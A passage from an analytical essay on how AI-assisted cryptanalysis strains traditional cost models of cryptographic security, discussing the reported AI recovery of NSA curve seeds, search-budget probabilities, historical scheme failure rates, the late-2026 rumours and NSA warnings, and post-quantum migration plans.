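This calculation benefits from hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance that the search would succeed. HAWK was also a young scheme, whereas Lenstra and Verheul deliberately covered only systems that seemed unlikely to fail suddenly. Even so, they warned that "a single bright idea" could upset their figures. Their examples include the knapsack schemes of the 1980s, an early family of public-key systems that a new kind of attack wiped out. People had that idea without AI, but an attacker can now buy repeated chances at such an idea at a known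 price, instead of waiting for someone to have it.

### Attacks that exist but nobody knows

A security level can fall suddenly because it describes what people know. Phillip Rogaway's *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2006) explains why it is hard to define security in any other way. A hash function such as SHA-256 has more possible inputs than outputs, so collisions exist, and a program that just prints one would finish almost instantly. Cryptographers therefore can't correctly say that no fast program finds a collision, and the function is secure because nobody knows how to write such a program.

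Rogaway's solution was to write security proofs as explicit instructions for turning one attack into another. For a signature scheme that uses a hash function, the proof shows how to turn any attack on the signatures into a hash collision, so anyone who knew such an attack would also know a collision. The conclusion then depends on what people know rather than on which programs exist. AI can change which attacks people know, though not which exist, and Rogaway's definition puts no limit on how fast that knowledge could grow.

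Cryptographers often define b bits of security to mean that no attack taking fewer than about 2^b steps is likely to succeed. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013), by Bernstein and Tanja Lange, gives strong evidence that attacks of about 2^85 steps exist against AES-128 and the elliptic curve P-256, both of which are supposed to provide 128 bits of security. The attacks rely on enormous tables that someone has to calculate in advance. For P-256, the table would have about 2^85 entries and take about 2^170 steps to calculate, far more than the 2^128 steps needed to break a key without it.

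These attacks therefore don't endanger anyone, as Bernstein and Lange emphasised, but the usual definition doesn't count the cost of preparing them. Measuring cost as hardware multiplied by time solves the problem for a single key. A table of 2^85 entries used for 2^85 steps then costs about 2^170, so the ordinary attack again costs less.

### A trained model as precomputation

Training an AI model looks similar to calculating such a table, because both take a very large amount of computation once and little for each use afterwards. AI companies spread the cost of training over millions of customers who want help with other things, so an attacker pays even less of the initial cost than Bernstein and Lange's would. A cost model that counts only the computation needed to run an attack leaves out both calculating the table and training the AI.

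A trained model used only as a table of precomputed results would not help against P-256, though. For attacks that treat points as meaningless labels, Shoup's lower bound applies to the preparation and the attack combined, so together they must take at least about 2^128 steps. A training run of 10^30 operations, far larger than any that companies have reported, is only about 2^100. Even if the whole run went into preparing such an attack, breaking a key afterwards would still take about 2^128 steps. Training can help only by leading to an attack that uses more of the scheme's structure.

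That possibility also makes it much harder to predict how much training will help. Quadrupling the size of Bernstein and Lange's table halves the number of steps per key, but nobody has a formula for how much an extra year of training reduces the computation needed to break a lattice scheme. A model can also work on schemes invented after its training, whereas a table for P-256 is useless against any other curve. Once the model has found an attack, anyone who has a description of the attack can run it without the model.

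### The origin of the NSA's curve seeds

In October 2026 an AI model solved a 25-year-old puzzle that needed little computation; the hard part was knowing what to compute. P-256 and four related curves come from 160-bit numbers called seeds. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining how it had chosen them, and NIST adopted the curves in 2000. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until one gave a curve with a secret weakness.

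According to the usual story, Jerry Solinas of the NSA made the seeds by hashing joke sentences such as "Jerry deserves a raise." In the version the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda quotes, Solinas lost the exact wording and later tried every similar phrase he could think of, but found no match. In 2023, the year Solinas died, Valsorda offered a reward for finding the wording.

The story was wrong, and there were no phrases to recover. Anthropic reported on 16 October that an internal Claude model had traced the seeds to lrand48, a standard C random-number generator, started from the computer's clock. The model took less than half an hour. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), it worked from the assumption that the NSA's software had used a common 1990s generator, and compared 34 possible combinations with the published seeds. In several seeds,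 the top bits of every 32-bit block were zero, as they would be with lrand48. The odds of this happening by chance were 1 in 5,810.

For the five curves, the model then used lattice reduction to recover the generator's internal state, and ran the generator backwards to its starting value. It recovered ten starting values, including those for some related curves, and all were times between May 1997 and April 1998. The seed for P-256 was the 1,842nd candidate from a run that began on 16 August 1997. The recovered states reproduce all 160 bits of each seed, as news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* explains, so anyone can check the result.

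No search through English sentences could have succeeded, however much computing power it used. But a search became easy once someone suspected that the seeds came from lrand48 and a clock. A year has about 31.5 million seconds. Producing 1,842 candidates for each second takes about 1.2 × 10^12 steps if the generator runs once for each of a seed's 20 bytes. At a billion steps a second, that takes about 20 minutes and costs a few cents. An estimate of the computing cost would therefore have ranged from prohibitive to almost zero, depending on whether the attacker had guessed how the seeds were made.

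Informed guessing worked because an ordinary program had produced the seeds in a predictable way. The result does not break the curves or reveal anyone's private key, and the same method would not help against keys from a good source of randomness. It is unclear how hard people had looked, since the reward was only $36,864 and the accepted story was misleading. TechRadar quotes a line from the model's log in which the answer is described as "such an obvious thing".

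Nobody has explained the seed of another curve, B-163, or how the NSA chose the starting points on four of the five curves. news.at reports that the NSA published the first candidate that gave a valid curve, but ENTER.CO's *Curvas ECDSA* reports that the software skipped some candidates that gave valid curves, for unknown reasons. Anthropic considers it implausible that the NSA skipped them to choose a weak curve.

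### The missing price of programmers

Cost models also leave out the people who write the attack software. Lenstra and Verheul priced a basic PC at $100 when they compared hardware costs, but they did not include the cost of programmers. Judging by their own figures, engineering seems to matter. They projected that a $130,000 machine built in 1998 should have found a DES key in 4.6 hours. The machine built for that sum took 112 hours, about 24 times as long. The explanation they cite is that the project was small, and each doubling of its budget would have quadrupled the performance.

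Suppose an attack costs $5,000 per key to run, but a specialist team would charge $2 million to write the code. A criminal group with $100,000 can't afford the attack. If AI reduces the price of the code to $20,000, the group can buy it and break 16 keys with the rest. The attack still takes the same number of steps, so the scheme's security level hasn't changed, but many more people can now carry it out. Some of them already had the money but couldn't find anyone to write the code, because few programmers can do this work and many would refuse.

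Lenstra and Verheul call it "wishful thinking" to base security on something that merely happens to be difficult at the moment, so they would not have relied on the cost of writing attack software. If someone followed their advice and chose a key that is too expensive to attack even with perfect software, the key is still too expensive to attack when software becomes cheap. Cheaper software matters for weak keys that people left in use because attacking them seemed like too much trouble, such as 1,024-bit RSA keys in old equipment.

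### The case for cost models

Users of cost models can reply that the models were never meant to predict discoveries, and that their errors are mostly on the safe side. Lenstra and Verheul systematically underestimate the work an attack needs. Their formula predicts that factoring the 829-bit number RSA-250 in 2020 would take about 50 years on a single 1999 PC. The actual computation took 2,700 core-years on much faster processors, so published factoring methods have improved far more slowly than Lenstra and Verheul allowed for.

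They also allowed for secret progress in attacks, asking, "Does anyone seriously believe that published attacks represent the state of the art?" When Wiener presented a design for a machine to break DES in 1993, someone offered him a similar machine that was already five years old, at 85% of the price.

Users can also update the inputs. HAWK's designers, for example, withdrew it before anyone depended on it. A cautious planner could also allow for a sudden discovery. If factoring became 2^26 times easier, as breaking HAWK-256 did, Lenstra and Verheul's RSA key for 2030 would need about 3,880 bits instead of 2,493, which many systems could handle.

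Updating is a good defence against steady progress and published attacks. But an attacker who buys a search can keep the result secret, and then nobody else knows to update. Updating also comes too late for traffic that someone has already recorded. And a planner has no good reason to choose an allowance of 2^26, because the discovery that made HAWK-256 2^26 times easier to break made HAWK-1024 about 2^106 times easier.

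### Adding the search to the model

An amended model would give the attacker a budget for finding new attacks as well as one for running them. It needs the price of a search, s, and the chance that a search succeeds. The simplest assumption is that every search has the same independent chance, but this is probably wrong. If a scheme has no weakness that the AI model is able to find, the thousandth search will fail just like the first. So it is better to separate the chance h that the scheme has a weakness within the model's reach from the chance q that one search finds it if it is there. With a search budget B, the probability of finding an attack is

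P = h × (1 − (1 − q)^(B/s))

The table uses Anthropic's price of $100,000 per search. In the third column, each search independently has a 1% chance of success. In the last column, h and q are both 10%, so the first search also has a 1% chance. These percentages are only for illustration.

| Search budget | Searches | Every search independent | Weakness may not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
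| $1 million | 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| $10 million | 100 | 63% | 10% |
| $100 million | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

An attacker who can spend $100 million is almost certain to succeed under one assumption and has a 10% chance under the other, even though both give the same result for a single search. To tell which assumption is right, researchers would need results from repeated searches of the same scheme. Anthropic has begun to audit other schemes, and if it published the audits that find nothing, they would be as useful for this purpose as the successes. The cost model's inputs would also need frequent revision because, by Anthropic's account, language models went within one year from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed.

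A successful search may also produce an attack that nobody can run, as with seven-round AES. A full model would therefore need, for each level of resources, the probability of finding an attack that requires less than that to run. This probability could be much lower for an attack that needs few resources than for one that is merely publishable.

The last addition is correlation between the failures of different schemes. Suppose a messaging app combines two schemes so that an attacker has to break both, and each has a 5% chance of failing within ten years. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If any attack that breaks one also breaks the other, the chance is 5%, and the second scheme adds no protection. The evidence on how correlated failures are is mixed so far. The HAWK attack didn't carry over to Falcon, even though both are lattice schemes, but Anthropic's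 quantum attack applies to a family of structured lattices.

NIST tried to reduce this kind of risk in March 2025, when it chose HQC, a scheme based on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM, which is based on lattices. Using different mathematics protects against an idea that works only on lattices, but it gives less protection against a better AI model, which could raise the chance of a discovery in both areas at once. If a new model raised each scheme's chance of failing from 5% to 10%, the chance of both failing would rise from 0.25% to 1%, even if the attacks had nothing in common.

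## Estimating an upper limit from history, failed attempts and undisclosed findings

The 5% and 10% chances of failure in those examples are invented. Better figures could come from counting how often schemes have failed, or how often AI searches have found nothing. But neither count would include attacks that someone has found and kept secret, and in December 2026 the NSA announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting systems in use.

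### How often schemes fail

In 2023 Daniel Bernstein counted how many of the 69 submissions that NIST accepted into its post-quantum competition in 2017 had been broken. He treated a submission as broken if known attacks made its smallest version easier to break than AES-128. By that test 48% had failed, including a quarter of those still unbroken when the first round ended in January 2019, which is roughly 6% a year over about five years. NIST's selection did not screen out the weak schemes, since 36% of the submissions it picked for the second round had failed by 2023. One reason may be that cryptanalysts spend most of their time on schemes still in the competition.

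Some of these schemes narrowly missed the benchmark and could have been repaired with longer keys, but others collapsed. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of three signature finalists when Ward Beullens showed in February 2022 that a laptop could recover a key for its smallest version in a weekend. SIKE reached the fourth round in July 2022, and later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack on it. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) recounts that the attack needs only an hour on a standard PC. The attack uses a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. People had studied the problem behind SIKE for eleven years without noticing that the theorem applied to it. If AI models are best at recombining known results, they should find this kind of flaw sooner than people.

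AES and RSA have much better records. The designers of AES published it in 1998 under the name Rijndael, and the best attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 still takes more than a quarter of the work of trying every key. RSA has weakened gradually since 1977 as factoring methods improved, and its users responded with longer keys. But AES and RSA are the obvious examples partly because they lasted. The hash function MD5, which dates from 1992, was in wide use when Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found collisions in 2004. SHA-1, a US standard from 1995, lasted until 2017, when researchers produced an actual collision.

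New attacks can weaken even a very old scheme. In August 2026, researchers published an attack on McEliece's code-based scheme, which had resisted cryptanalysts for nearly 50 years. AI Frontiers reports that they acknowledged AI's help with their proof. Their preliminary estimates suggest that finding a key would take less computation than NIST's benchmark. That doesn't necessarily make the attack practical, since an attack on HAWK-512 also falls below its benchmark, but nobody has the resources to run it.

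All these rates describe what human researchers achieved with the number of people then working on the problem. AI Frontiers notes that the Cryptology ePrint Archive received about 2,300 papers in 2025, which suggests a few thousand active researchers and perhaps a few hundred in any one branch of post-quantum cryptography. Suppose 300 people study a family of schemes and 6% of the schemes fail each year. If AI adds the equivalent of 3,000 more people, and failures rise in proportion to effort, one year of research becomes equivalent to eleven years at the old rate. The chance that a given scheme fails within the year then rises from 6% to 49%.

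That estimate is probably too high, because copies of a model repeat one another's work and the weakest schemes fail first, leaving stronger ones. It could be too low if models find attacks that no number of people would have found. So for schemes that people designed without AI, the human failure rate is more useful as a lower limit than as an upper one.

### What failed searches can rule out

Suppose a laboratory runs k independent searches for an attack on a scheme, and all of them fail. If each search succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For large k, the limit is about 3/k, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 60 failures, it is about 3/60, or 5%. A larger p is still possible, but the chance of 60 failures would then be less than 5%.

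This limits the estimated chance that a single search succeeds, but an attacker can pay for many. If each search had a 5% chance, another 60 searches would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success, so the 60 failures hardly limit the estimated chance of success for an attacker with the same budget as the laboratory. To show that an attacker who runs N searches has at most a 5% chance overall, a defender needs about 58 × N failures. Showing this for an attacker with $100 million, enough for 1,000 searches at the price of the HAWK attack, would take about 58,000 failed searches and cost $5.8 billion.

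The same rule applies to years. AES has gone 28 years without a practical break, so if the chance of one is the same every year, the upper limit is roughly 10% a year. The other four finalists in the AES competition also date from 1998 and have no practical breaks. Counting all five together gives 140 years without a break and a limit of about 2% a year, although cryptanalysts have studied the other four much less than AES. Both limits use only the number of years without a break. Cryptographers also know how the cipher works and why the known attacks stop after about seven rounds, so most would put the chance for AES far lower than either figure.

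More seriously, runs of one model are not independent. They share the same training, so they tend to try the same ideas and stop for the same reasons. In its first runs on AES, Claude did not attempt the problem because it assumed there was nothing to find. If Anthropic had started 60 copies with those instructions, all 60 would probably have failed, and the 3/k rule would have put the chance of success at no more than 5% per run. Yet a few messages of encouragement were enough for Claude to find a new attack within days.

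Survey statisticians have a rough correction for correlated data. If the average correlation between two runs is r, k runs carry about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. The table applies this correction to 60 failures.

| Correlation between runs | Equivalent number of independent runs | 95% upper limit on success per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.05 | 15 | 18% |
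| 0.2 | 4.7 | 47% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |

Even a small correlation between runs makes the limit much weaker, and nobody can estimate the correlation from runs that all failed. A laboratory could estimate it on weakened schemes, where some runs succeed, and could reduce it by varying the models, instructions and tools.

Failures are also more informative if the AI model is good at finding weaknesses. In the search model of the previous section, h is the chance that a scheme has a weakness within the AI model's reach, and q is the chance that one search finds it. Suppose h starts at 10%. If q is 10%, then 60 independent failures reduce h to about 0.02%. If q is 1%, they reduce it only to 5.7%. So how reassuring an AI model's failures on ML-KEM are depends on how often it finds comparable flaws in schemes that have them.

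An upper limit calculated by a laboratory no longer applies once a stronger model arrives. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Mythos 5 broke most of the schemes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed to break. Defenders can repeat the searches with each new model and replace any scheme that starts to look weak, but an attacker who recorded traffic in 2026 can still try to decrypt it with a 2036 model.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group urges AI laboratories to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Outsiders need the amount of effort to calculate any upper limit, and a list of methods would help them judge how similar the runs were. The group already treats Anthropic's failure to improve quantum attacks on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that those schemes are secure. But its statement does not give the number of searches behind that failure,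 so nobody can calculate a limit from it.

### The rumours of late November

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic privately sent its lattice results to several of the cryptographers who later formed the review group. Rumours grew over the next two weeks, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). On 24 November, Scott Aaronson wrote in a comment on his blog that he had heard "many, many rumors" of a polynomial-time factoring method at one or both of the leading laboratories. He has since struck through the comment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*.

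In a post the next day, Scott Aaronson was "virtually certain" that the laboratories had some major cryptographic result, but much less sure that it concerned factoring. He had not seen a result and said the story might have changed as people passed it on, according to ASCII.jp's *AIが暗号技術を揺るがす発見？*. Charles Guillemet, the technology chief of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, had heard of three breakthroughs, which CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’* lists as factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE, the most structured version of the lattice problem. The last of these matches what Anthropic published a few days later, at least in subject.

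On 26 November, *Nature* ran a story about a possible breakthrough, as Knodel recounts. Two days later an app developer, Franz Bruckhoff, posted that he had heard rumours that a laboratory had cracked RSA-2048. Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people, and the claim spread widely. On 29 November Stephen Weis of Anthropic pointed to the review group's new website, which promised a forthcoming statement. Hours later, an organiser of an MIT workshop changed a session's title from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion", according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that Weis had to explain that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he had not meant to hint at anything.

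Anthropic published its papers the following day, and they did not concern RSA. That suggested a theoretical result had grown into a rumour of a practical break. But on 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in current use (quoted in PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). The agency did not name the companies or the algorithms, or say whether the discoveries went beyond those already public (Sabin, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, 2026).

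In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other US bodies said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies backed the call to upgrade, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes a statement in which Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advised organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, and most others to take a measured approach.

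The latest reports appeared on 3 and 4 December. The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the request came weeks earlier, before the rumours. According to Cornelißen's (2026) summary of the newspaper's account, *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, the NSA has also spent months using AI to test cryptographic standards and keeps the results secret. The Financial Times reported that unpublished breakthroughs, rather than the lattice papers, had prompted the NSA's warning.

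| Claim | Who made it | Support as of 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| An AI laboratory has broken RSA-2048 | People on social media | None. No laboratory claims it, and Faisal's account of the newspaper reports denies it |
| A quantum attack on structured lattices exists in theory | Anthropic | Published papers and an outside assessment |
| AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect some systems in use | NSA | An official statement without details |
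| The discoveries behind the warning are not the lattice papers | Financial Times | A newspaper report without official confirmation |
| The NSA asked two laboratories to pause cryptography research | New York Times and Financial Times | Unnamed sources; neither the NSA nor the companies confirmed or denied it |

### What the secrecy implies

The official statements are compatible with a wide range of discoveries. The joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so the threat could still be one or the other. At the mild end, Google DeepMind's public work on forging 1,024-bit RSA signatures would count as a discovery that affects some systems in use.

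The NSA is telling the operators of America's own military and intelligence systems to adopt a suite of algorithms that relies on ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It would be unlikely to do so if it knew of a practical attack on either, so the undisclosed discoveries more likely concern older public-key schemes, or particular ways of using them. This inference would fail if the agency knew of weaknesses in both old and new schemes and considered the old ones more urgent.

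Bitcoin provides a different kind of evidence, because early coins worth billions of dollars are locked to elliptic-curve public keys that anyone can read. A thief with a practical attack on Bitcoin's curve could take them. According to the trading platform Coinbase, nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical break of a major blockchain's signature scheme by 28 November. A criminal group is therefore unlikely to have such an attack, but an intelligence agency would leave the coins alone to avoid revealing what it could do.

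Agencies have kept this kind of secret for a long time. IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, but the NSA asked them not to publish it, and the public learned of it only when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it around 1990. Mathematicians at the British agency GCHQ invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, but the government did not reveal this until 1997. Secrets that AI models find may not last as long. Models from two companies attacked HAWK by different routes, and two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis at about the same time. If one laboratory's model can find an attack, a competitor's model may find it within months, even if the NSA asks the first laboratory not to publish it.

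A laboratory could prove that it has an attack without revealing how the attack works. According to Aaronson in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Google did something similar with its elliptic-curve circuits out of caution. For factoring, publishing the factors of RSA-2048 would be enough. But a laboratory cannot prove that it has no attack, so public failures cannot give a firm upper limit on what AI can do. If the newspapers are right about the pause, outsiders may soon see fewer reports of both failures and successes.

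### The case that AI could end public-key encryption

AI Frontiers published the fullest argument for a high limit in September 2026, before any of these rumours. It starts from how few ways there are to build public-key encryption. Many functions scramble their input well enough to make a symmetric cipher, and it would be surprising if one method reversed them all. But only a few highly structured problems let strangers agree on a key, and some of those have already failed. A large enough quantum computer could solve factoring, and ordinary computers have broken SIKE. Perhaps any structure that allows key agreement also lets an eavesdropper recover the key. We would then be in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt, where symmetric encryption is possible but public-key encryption is not.

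The second step in the argument is that AI should become good at cryptanalysis for the same reason that it became good at mathematics and programming. A computer can check whether an attack recovers the key, so a laboratory can train a model on thousands of attempts and reward it for success. Weakened ciphers supply problems of increasing difficulty. This training works for attacks that are practical to run, but less well for attacks like the one on seven-round AES, which took people weeks to check. A model that does well on weakened ciphers may also have learned tricks that don't extend to full ones.

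AI can also supply much more labour than a few hundred specialists, and it can follow up every tedious lead. The attack on AES came after 200 failed variants, which suggests that such persistence helps. How much the extra labour helps depends on the correlation between runs, because a million copies that all produce the same idea add little to what one copy would find.

The last step does not require AI to break everything. NIST estimates that it takes 10 to 20 years to bring a new algorithm into general use. If attacks on individual schemes became frequent enough, each replacement would fail before people had finished installing it. How likely this is depends on the failure rate. If migration takes 15 years and a scheme has a 6% chance of failing each year, it has a 60% chance of failing before the migration ends. At 1% a year the chance is 14%, and at 0.1% it is 1.5%. Schemes in NIST's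 competition failed at a rate of 6% a year, but the ones NIST chose as standards have survived far more scrutiny than a typical entrant.

### The case that AI will strengthen cryptography

Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, thinks AI is becoming good at cryptanalysis at the right time. This implies that many of its attacks will hit candidate schemes, as happened to HAWK. In the best case, Green expects people to gain real confidence in the problems that survive and a much sounder research literature. A scheme that had withstood years of AI search would then deserve more trust than RSA had earned when people came to depend on it.

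Vinod Vaikuntanathan, another member of the review group, says this depends on money and effort. Knodel quotes his warning that cryptography cannot rely only on the hope that today's assumptions survive AI. He wants considerable resources to go into attacking those assumptions and finding "more robust foundations". Anthropic's lattice papers give some idea of how this might work, since they also strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices.

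This argument holds only if some practical public-key scheme is secure, defenders have models at least as good as the attackers', and the people who find attacks tell the public. Defenders must also be able to replace a broken scheme before attackers exploit it.

Both sides accept the published attacks but disagree about whether weaknesses will run out and who will learn of them first. Green is right if every family of schemes has only a few flaws, because more searching then makes the surviving schemes safer. If flaws keep turning up, more searching only shortens the time each scheme stays secure. The public record up to December 2026 fits Green's view better, since AI's practical attacks have broken candidate schemes, weakened versions, neglected designs and faulty code. A practical attack on a scheme that had survived decades of study would be strong evidence for the other side, and the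 August attack on McEliece's scheme is the closest so far.

Recent events do not clearly support either side of the debate over disclosure. AI Frontiers predicted that governments would keep such results secret and that the public might never learn of them. The reported request to the laboratories fits the prediction of government secrecy. But by issuing a public warning, the NSA also let rival governments know that there is something to look for.

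### Migration dates

Governments and companies must choose dates for replacing old encryption schemes without knowing the limit. Most of the dates below come from planning for quantum computers, and none comes from a published estimate of what AI can do.

| Who | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Cloudflare | Its own post-quantum target, which it has brought forward | 2027 |
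| Google | Its own migration | 2029 |
| US agencies, most important systems | Post-quantum key establishment | End of 2030 |
| US agencies, most important systems | Post-quantum signatures | End of 2031 |
| US agencies, other systems | Full migration | 2035 |
| UK organisations | An inventory and an initial plan | 2028 |
| UK organisations | The highest-priority systems | 2031 |
| UK organisations | Full migration | 2035 |

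The US federal government's 2030 deadline applies only to key establishment in the most important systems, according to dates MeriTalk takes from a June memo by the White House budget office. Otto, who gives less detail, describes 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal government. The UK dates are the NCSC's advice, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

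The memo puts key establishment before signatures because an attacker can store encrypted traffic and decrypt it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for x years and migration takes y years, then x + y has to be less than the time until someone can break the old scheme. Suppose an agency finishes migrating at the end of 2030 and its messages must stay secret for ten years. Its last messages under the old scheme are safe only if that scheme holds until the end of 2040. Shifting the 2030 deadline by a year shifts the 2040 date by a year, whether the break comes from a quantum computer or an AI model.

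Migration is further along on the web than these dates suggest. Cloudflare says about 73% of the human traffic reaching its network already uses post-quantum encryption, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Most of the remaining work is in equipment and internal systems that are harder to change.

### Hybrids and replaceable algorithms

Moving to ML-KEM protects against a new attack on RSA or elliptic curves, but makes users depend on structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group therefore encourages hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations so an attacker has to break both. The group also wants NIST to standardise more kinds of public-key scheme, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

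The most common hybrid combines ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve scheme. In one widely used version, the elliptic-curve part adds only 32 bytes to an ML-KEM-768 public key of 1,184 bytes. It guards against an AI-discovered attack on lattices that runs on ordinary computers. It doesn't help once an attacker has a large quantum computer, which would break the elliptic-curve part and leave only ML-KEM. Combining ML-KEM with a code-based scheme such as HQC would cover that case too, but takes several kilobytes more per connection.

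Dropping structured lattices altogether at the first sign of weakness could be a mistake. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who is also in the review group, warns in ITPro that premature changes could do more harm than good. Bernstein's count supports him, because it shows that new schemes often fail, and a hurried replacement would probably be a newer scheme that fewer people had attacked. Adding a second scheme carries less of this risk than replacing the first.

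If nobody can say how long a scheme will last, the time it takes to replace it matters more. This is the reason for cryptographic agility, the ability to change algorithms without rebuilding the systems that use them. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA wants new equipment to have spare memory and processing power for future algorithms. Replacement often takes years because many applications and devices contain their own copies of the cryptographic code, and each copy needs a separate update. Owners should isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately.

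Like any update, agility can't protect traffic that attackers have already recorded, and it doesn't help against attacks that defenders don't know about. A system that accepts several algorithms may also let an attacker trick both parties into choosing the weakest one. Devices use digital signatures to decide which updates to accept, so an attacker who could forge those signatures could install their own software instead of the fix.

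The NSA gives priority to the signatures on firmware, the basic software built into a device, and to the hardware that checks them, because these may be impossible to change after purchase. Some of the signature schemes it approves for firmware rely only on hash functions, so they would remain secure even if AI found attacks on every structured problem that public-key encryption uses.

For encryption itself, AI Frontiers proposes a fallback for that case, which people could build now and might never need. Users would share secret keys in advance with trusted intermediaries, much as a SIM card shares one with a phone company, and the intermediaries would supply a fresh key for each connection. Each key would be split among five intermediaries, and reconstructing it would take three of them, so no single one could read the traffic. If the five were in different countries, no single government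 could compel enough of them to cooperate. Users would still have to trust that no three of them would collude, which end-to-end encryption does not require today.
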